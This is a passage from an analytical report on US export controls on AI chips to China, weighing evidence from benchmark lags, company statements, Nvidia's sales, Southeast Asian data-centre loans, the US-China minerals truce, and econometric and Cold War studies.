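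Other factors also affect the lag. Distillation and published research shorten it, while Chinese developers' much smaller budgets lengthen it. The researchers behind the most successful Chinese models may also simply have been very good. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes American companies that have a commanding lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". The December scores suggest that they may have started to pull away.

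Testers usually compare released models, so the measured gap also shrinks whenever an American developer holds back its best one. scaling01 therefore also estimates that China will take about nine to eleven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to match it, roughly double the lag found by looking backwards from K3. Chinese developers can hold models back too, but those that depend on open releases to win customers have less reason to.

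Benchmarks measure one copy of a model working on one problem, usually with a fixed token limit. A chip shortage might hardly affect a company's scores, even if it meant the company could run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and deploy fewer agents.

The lag fell from 14 months in 2024 to about five by mid-2026, while the United States increased its share of the world's compute. This counts against the simplest theory of denial, in which a smaller share of compute means a longer lag. Supporters of the controls can answer that Chinese developers were still using stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips as well as H20s, and that distillation hid part of the shortage. The test results fit that explanation about as well as they fit the view that chips matter less than expected.

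The lag puts a rough upper limit on how much the controls can have delayed China's best models, unless Chinese developers would have overtaken the Americans with unlimited chips. In mid-2026 the lag was about four to eight months for released models, or perhaps a year counting models that American developers had not released.

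## What firms and governments did when access changed

Within weeks of a new rule, companies and governments cancel orders, ration supplies to customers, write off stock or retaliate. A chip shortage may take a year to show up in benchmarks, because they compare finished models. Washington has abruptly changed China's access to chips several times since early 2025, so companies' and governments' behaviour can be compared before and after each change. These comparisons are rough, because other things usually changed at the same time and most of the people describing the effects have something to gain or lose.

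### What Chinese executives have said on the record

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the chip embargo was his company's main constraint. In February 2025, weeks after its R1 model made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting software developers add credit to their accounts because it was short of server capacity. Z.ai cut daily sales of its programming subscription to a fifth of their earlier level in January 2026, also because it lacked computing power. American AI companies ration popular services too, so neither case proves that export controls caused the shortage.

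At a Beijing conference that month, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

Chinese chips were a slow substitute at first. Jiang Tao, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, said in 2025 that Huawei's 910B had initially trained iFlytek's models a fifth as efficiently as Nvidia's chips. Joint work with Huawei raised that to nearly four-fifths within months. DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips the same year went worse, so results seem to depend heavily on the model and the engineers.

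Tencent's capital spending fell after Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. It was 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, just before the ban, then 19.1 billion in the second and 13.0 billion in the third. In November the company said the supply of AI chips would keep its spending that year below its forecast. But Alibaba faced the same ban, and its spending rose from about 25 billion yuan in the first quarter to 39 billion in the second. Tencent may also have bought early in anticipation of the ban, which would exaggerate the fall.

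In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. That is compatible with the later complaint, since a company short of chips can keep training models while turning away cloud customers. These statements to investors are probably the best evidence of a shortage from inside China, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading its shareholders.

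### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

The most detailed reports of delay appeared a week after the limits on rented chips took effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes the plans of Z.ai and Moonshot, relying on unnamed sources.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. It missed that date, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. The new limits on renting could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4 instead, building it on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

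Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Its last three came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally be due around January 2027. Without overseas chips, it would come out in mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The article also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

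The two cases are evidence about different policies. Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rental rule arrived, so its missed date is stronger evidence about the American developers' defences than about chip controls. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, which has not happened yet.

If the forecast is right, the effect on Moonshot would be large. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the American frontier on release day, as K3 was on one measure. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows to 11 months just before the next release and averages eight, whereas with a release every 12 months the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other Chinese developers release models in between.

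According to Yam News' *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Reuters report and others, Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in an Indonesian data centre, has rented more computing in Europe, and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. At late-November prices, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, or 11 times the computing power that a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The same threshold applies in Europe, so renting there only partly avoids the restriction.

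Moonshot has also reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy. In July it denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that looked like distillation, and named Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai among the companies responsible. If better defences delayed GLM-5.5, then distillation had helped considerably to keep Chinese models close to American ones, as supporters of the controls have argued.

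Anonymous insiders may have reasons to overstate the delays. An engineer may prefer to blame US export controls rather than a failed training run, and a company that wants Beijing to allow more Nvidia imports benefits from reports of delays. But Z.ai and Moonshot also have a reason to hide a shortage, because both need customers and investors to believe that the next model is coming. Neither company replied to Reuters' questions. Release dates will be better evidence, although a model can also be late for ordinary technical reasons.

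### Nvidia's lost sales

The H20 ban affected Nvidia's accounts almost immediately. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supplier orders it no longer needed. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its own chip for China.

| Quarter ending | H20 or licensed Hopper sales to China ($ billion) | Nvidia's total revenue ($ billion) | Share |
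|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.6 | 44.1 | 10% |
| July 2025 | 0 | 46.7 | 0% |
| October 2025 | about 0.05 | 57.0 | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | 2.4 | 115.8 | 2% |

*The April 2025 figure is for all H20 sales. Nvidia designed the chip for China.*

Chip sales to China barely recovered after Washington lifted the ban in July 2025, so by then the limit was mostly on the Chinese side. Sales resumed in 2026 with the H200, then stopped again.

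The table is also relevant to the argument that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to pay for research. Nvidia's total revenue grew to more than two and a half times its earlier level while China's share fell from a tenth to almost nothing. The company would presumably have earned more with free access to China, but probably not $50 billion more, the value Huang has put on that market, because when chips are scarce it can sell many of those barred from China to other customers. The H20 was an exception because few customers outside China wanted it, though one bought about $650 million worth.

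### Data centres with Chinese tenants

The rental rule affected a different group of sellers in November 2026. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Those customers would have needed licences anyway, so the suppliers were mostly complying.

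Banks reacted nearly as quickly. Lenders increasingly want to see an export licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). The largest is a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. Bloomberg did not report that any of the four deals had collapsed.

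The number of projects at risk depends on who the tenants are, which operators rarely disclose. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports a gloomier guess from one anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project, that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". The same source said that operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed to lock in the price, so they might never have built some of that capacity.

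Ronit Jain, head of the computing exchange Liquid Compute, says Asian data-centre operators that served Chinese companies now have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to Americans (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That is still 58% more than a year earlier, and new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so there is no general glut. If Americans buy this capacity, the rule will add to US computing power as well as reducing China's.

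Some of the trouble started before the rule. Thailand had suspended construction on 49 data-centre projects by early September (Gao, 2026, *Thailand pauses 49 data center projects*), and Malaysia's industry already faced doubts about financing and returns (The Star, 2026, *Potential US curb damper on DC boom*). A lender that was already reluctant could use the rule as an excuse not to lend. But the rule probably caused much of the freeze in November, since banks singled out borrowers with Chinese tenants and asked them about licences. Whether the freeze lasts will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

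### The chips that Beijing turned away

China's government has also limited Chinese companies' access to American chips. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied building. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Howard Lutnick had just said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which probably added to the officials' opposition. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

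Beijing at first treated the much more powerful H200 similarly. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had been telling agents the chip was not permitted, and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month the government reportedly approved several hundred thousand H200s for three large companies, with conditions.

Chinese companies and their suppliers asked for licences covering millions of chips, rented chips abroad and paid smugglers' prices, which suggests that China does need the chips. Stan reports that a B300 server now costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. If it holds the usual eight chips, renting the same number abroad at $7.19 per chip per hour would cost about $504,000 a year, so a buyer at the top price pays nearly seven years' rent up front. Perhaps few people pay that much, but nobody would pay close to it if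 chips were plentiful.

Chinese companies want to import more chips than their government allows. Beijing has reasons to refuse that have little to do with how many chips China needs this year. Huawei needs customers, Washington might cut off supply again, and looking desperate would weaken Beijing's bargaining position.

Refusing H200s also did China less harm while its companies could rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips abroad supply 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and would have supplied 32% by 2027, according to Garcia Herrero. Beijing could keep H200s off the mainland without stopping Moonshot from training K3 on Nvidia chips elsewhere. If the November rule closes that route and Beijing still turns away H200s in 2027, it will be much harder to argue that the shortage is severe.

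Beijing turned down chips worth roughly a year of Huawei's output to protect its own industry, which suggests a limit to how urgent it considers the problem. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power by 2028 would be unlikely to refuse them, so China's leaders either expect slower progress than Amodei does or think they can get enough chips in other ways.

### Minerals and the truce of November 2025

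China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. In December 2024, when the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

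The pressure affected chip policy. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal that restarted magnet shipments.

A second clash began that September over the Affiliates Rule. Previously, a company on the Entity List could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule automatically applied the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Ten days later, China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including on some goods made in other countries with Chinese material.

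Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October. Washington cut tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Beijing suspended its new rare-earth controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The truce left the limits on advanced chips in place.

This is the clearest case of retaliation making Washington give up an export control, at least temporarily. BIS estimated that suspending the rule would save only 245 licence applications in the year, but that figure understates the concession because it leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying. Tariffs were part of the same bargain, so it is unclear how much the retaliation over minerals achieved on its own.

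The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, with the rule returning automatically the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China matched this with two more months' relief for American companies it had penalised in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers 16 barred from receiving Chinese goods with military uses, and its *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) covers 11 barred from trading with or investing in China.

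A week later the United States announced the rental rule. On 17 November China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule broke with the consensus between the two presidents and that China would take countermeasures, which it did not name, if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry also asked for talks, days before Xi was to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

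On 24 November, Beijing extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. The pause was due to expire on 27 November, and Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse.

China may have shown restraint because the rule has not hurt it much yet. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, has said that the response will depend on the harm to Chinese companies, and that Beijing is being patient while Washington decides what it wants to do, according to The Straits Times. But Xi has other reasons to keep relations calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Trump's support for Huang's return to Nvidia may have reassured him. China's restraint is therefore poor evidence that its companies can manage without rented chips.

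The tariff relief, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and China's pauses in its export controls on rare earths and other minerals now expire on 10 January 2027. Data centres with Chinese tenants have until 17 February to get licences, so Beijing may have to decide whether to renew the truce before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the licensing requirement.

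## Statistical and historical studies

A Chinese company's sales may fall after a new US rule for other reasons, such as a change in demand or the wider economy. Economists therefore compare the company with similar ones that the rule didn't affect. They have used this method to study Chinese firms' revenue, patents and research spending, as well as American suppliers' losses. Most of these studies concern the Entity List, and much of their data predates the chip rules of October 2022.

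### How the comparison works

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in firms on the Entity List with changes in similar unlisted firms. Suppose the listed firms grow by 10% after listing, while the unlisted firms grow by 30%. If the listed firms would otherwise have grown by 30% too, listing reduced their growth by 20 percentage points, which data on the listed firms alone would not show.

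Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, set out three conditions for a fair comparison:

- **Parallel trends.** Without the rule, both groups would have moved alike, after adjusting for differences such as size.
- **No anticipation.** Firms did not change their behaviour before the rule applied to them.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of affected firm has similar unaffected firms to compare it with.

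The rule must also have no effect on the comparison group. If an unlisted firm wins customers from a listed rival, the gap between them is larger than the listed firm's loss.

Export controls make all of these conditions hard to meet. The US government lists firms because they are strategically important, Chinese companies stockpile before new rules take effect, and a company like Huawei has no close equivalent. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before a listing, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

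### Revenue and jobs at listed Chinese firms

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, compared 149 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. On average, listing cut revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. Listing had no significant effect on profit or solvency.

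These effects are surprisingly large for a policy that restricts a firm's purchases rather than its sales. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products became worse without American parts, customers avoided blacklisted suppliers, or firms could no longer fill orders.

The sample also covers only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms, because the rest lacked enough data. Each firm needed three years of accounts after listing, so firms that closed quickly are missing. The researchers could not see whether a listed firm had moved business to a new, unlisted company, which would reduce the listed firm's revenue but not China's output. The comparison firms come from the same industries, and some of them probably took over the listed firms' customers. The 58% is therefore much better evidence of harm to listed companies than of harm to Chinese industry.

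### Patents and research spending

Studies disagree about whether export controls increase or reduce innovation. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) compared 182 blacklisted firms, identified in a worldwide patent database, with firms that had similar patent histories. After blacklisting, patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations. Most of the decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. The study's main weakness is that patents measure innovation only indirectly, since a blacklisted firm may prefer to keep its inventions secret. The blacklistings in the main analysis also date from 2013 to 2019, before the chip rules.

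Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found the opposite for a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. They compared goods the rule covered with similar goods it narrowly left out. Chinese firms that had depended on the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. This comparison is probably fairer than one based on the Entity List, because officials chose goods, not individual Chinese firms. But many goods restricted in 2007 may have been far easier to replace than an advanced AI chip.

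*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also found increases in patents and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied similar companies from 2015 to 2022, comparing firms on the Entity List with firms that had been about as likely to be added but were not. They found no significant change in research spending. Total assets fell by about 6% in the first year, and government subsidies rose by about 23%.

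Hayakawa and Yang think that some earlier studies mistook shrinking firms for more innovative ones. Those studies divided research spending by total assets. If spending stays the same and assets fall by 6%, the ratio rises by

1 ÷ 0.94 − 1 ≈ 6.4%

although the firm is doing no more research. This can't explain the studies that found more patents or higher spending in absolute terms. The fall in assets is also uncertain, since it was no longer significant when Hayakawa and Yang used a second method.

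Some of the disagreement may arise because the effects differ with a firm's place in the supply chain. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, summarise their 2024 study, which used patent citations from 2000 to 2021 to measure how closely the two countries' technologies were linked. Listed Chinese firms and the downstream firms that use their technology became less profitable and less innovative. Upstream firms, which supply technology to the listed firms' sectors, became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues found a similar split in patents.

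AI developers are downstream users of chips, while Chinese chip designers and toolmakers could gain from replacing American suppliers. If the pattern carries over, controls would hurt China's AI developers for some years and help its chip industry, and both sides of the policy debate would be partly right.

Substitution was also expensive. Han and colleagues found that Chinese firms in fields with weaker links to American technology patented more but had lower profits, productivity and market values. SCCEI's *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, a Stanford summary of an earlier draft, reports that the patents came first and the lower productivity and value appeared after two to three years. A study covering only the first year could therefore make costly duplication look like success. However, links may weaken in fields that were already changing for other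 reasons, so the weaker links may not have caused these effects.

Knowledge also flows through the patents that American companies file in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared restricted and unrestricted fields and found that these filings fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields. Filings by Chinese and other non-American applicants did not fall significantly. But a company that can no longer sell a product in China has less reason to patent it there, so the decline may reflect the loss of markets more than a reduced flow of knowledge.

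### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined 156 US companies whose Chinese customers were put on a US export blacklist between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 trading days after a customer's listing was announced, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was about $130 billion.

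Compared with similar firms that also exported to China, the suppliers' revenue then fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, while their investment did not change significantly. They also dropped other Chinese customers who were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

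The Chinese firms adapted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, leaving their total number of suppliers about the same, and their existing suppliers in other countries earned more. But the data measure the number of supplier relationships, not their quality, so a Chinese supplier of slower chips counts the same as the American company it replaced.

The $130 billion measures investors' expectations, not money already lost, and is spread over 12 years of announcements. Nvidia alone lost more than four times as much market value on the day DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. For the results on revenue and jobs, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This tilts the sample towards badly affected firms, although the reported results are similar but noisier with those cases included.

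These losses can't be applied directly to AI chips, because the supplier data end in 2023, just as the AI boom was creating the shortage that has made it easier for Nvidia to replace its lost Chinese customers.

### Copied code and research on saving compute

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues look more directly at AI, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers who want to modify somebody else's project usually start by "forking" it, or copying it to their own account.

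The researchers counted forks in the five weeks before and after four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After the events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers counted as Chinese (about one extra fork every seven weeks) and by 0.012 among those counted as American (about one every 83 weeks). The difference was largest around the rules that restricted advanced chips.

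They also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for methods that save computing power, such as compressing models or training only a small part of the weights. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers' output on these methods grew relative to American researchers'.

Jin and colleagues call these patterns an association and do not claim that the controls caused them. Their methods give several reasons for that caution:

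- **Location.** They infer a developer's country from the time of day. Forks up to and including hour 17 count as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's records use Greenwich time, so unless the researchers converted it, the "Chinese" period covers 18 hours, including the European working day and the morning in New York. A rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large for China. The measured rise is 12 times as large, so this can't be the whole explanation.
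- **Other events.** DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, which probably led to many forks by itself. The week before the October 2022 rule was mostly a national holiday in China, so activity would have risen afterwards anyway. The researchers also compare language-model projects with other software, which should help with the holiday but not with V3.
- **Earlier policy.** The Chinese government had encouraged open technology since at least 2015.
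- **Growth in research.** Their formula for papers uses the number of contributions, not the share of all AI research. Chinese output on efficiency could therefore rise simply because Chinese researchers were publishing more about everything.

The study cites Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that restrictions encouraged Chinese substitutes, but they also found that the sanctioned firms themselves became less innovative. The forking data suggest that Chinese developers turned to open software around the time of the controls. But forking a project takes one click, so it is weak evidence that the developer went on to build a better model.

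### Controls on the Soviet Union

From the late 1940s until 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts CoCom's best-known failure, in which Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines. Soviet submarines then had quieter propellers, which made them much harder for NATO to track.

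The case shows how much damage one breach can do, but even here the size of the effect is uncertain. The Soviet navy was already trying to make its submarines quieter because it had learned from John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, how easily the United States could follow them.

Computers give a rough idea of the delay. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began producing compatible copies about seven or eight years later, in the early 1970s. CoCom can't account for all of that delay, because Soviet planners were slow to adopt new technology and had chosen to copy an existing machine. No similar country had the same planning system but free access to Western computers, so historians, like people studying China today, lack a comparison that would isolate the effect of the controls.

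The cost to the United States is somewhat easier to estimate. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls had cost the country about $9.3 billion, roughly 0.2% of the economy, and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Much of the loss came from lost sales to other Western countries. The New York Fed study found a similar side effect, with suppliers dropping Chinese customers that were not on any list.

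The comparison between Cold War controls and those on AI chips is limited. Albertson and colleagues describe Cold War controls as largely multilateral and aimed at particular goods and countries, while current policy also targets individual firms through global supply chains. China has a large commercial electronics industry and many more ways to find or build substitutes than the Soviet Union, which traded little with the West. However, an AI chip is much harder to copy than a 1960s computer.

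The milling machines are more like ASML's lithography machines than like AI chips. A machine tool can make parts for decades, so one illegal sale may do lasting harm. An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, so a smuggler has to keep supplying new ones. Cold War experience therefore supports strict limits on chipmaking tools more strongly than limits on the chips themselves.

### Why frontier models are missing

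Statistical studies can detect new suppliers, redirected research and sellers' losses because hundreds of firms leave records and each rule leaves many of them unaffected. Effects on frontier models are harder to detect this way, because China has perhaps ten leading developers and the chip rules applied to all of them at once. American developers make a poor comparison group, since they have far more money and may benefit when Nvidia can't sell its chips to China.

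None of these studies measures what a frontier model can do, and their usual measures are poor substitutes. A developer can publish an excellent model without patenting anything, or fall behind despite filing many patents. A shift towards research on efficiency could mean that Chinese developers had overcome the chip shortage, or that the shortage was taking up their best researchers' time.

The November 2026 limits on rented chips may allow a better test, because they affect some developers much more than others. Moonshot reportedly relied on chips abroad to develop Kimi K3, while a developer with enough chips of its own in China should be affected less. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups improve over the next year. With so few companies, one unusually good model could still decide the result, and Moonshot has already started looking for chips elsewhere.
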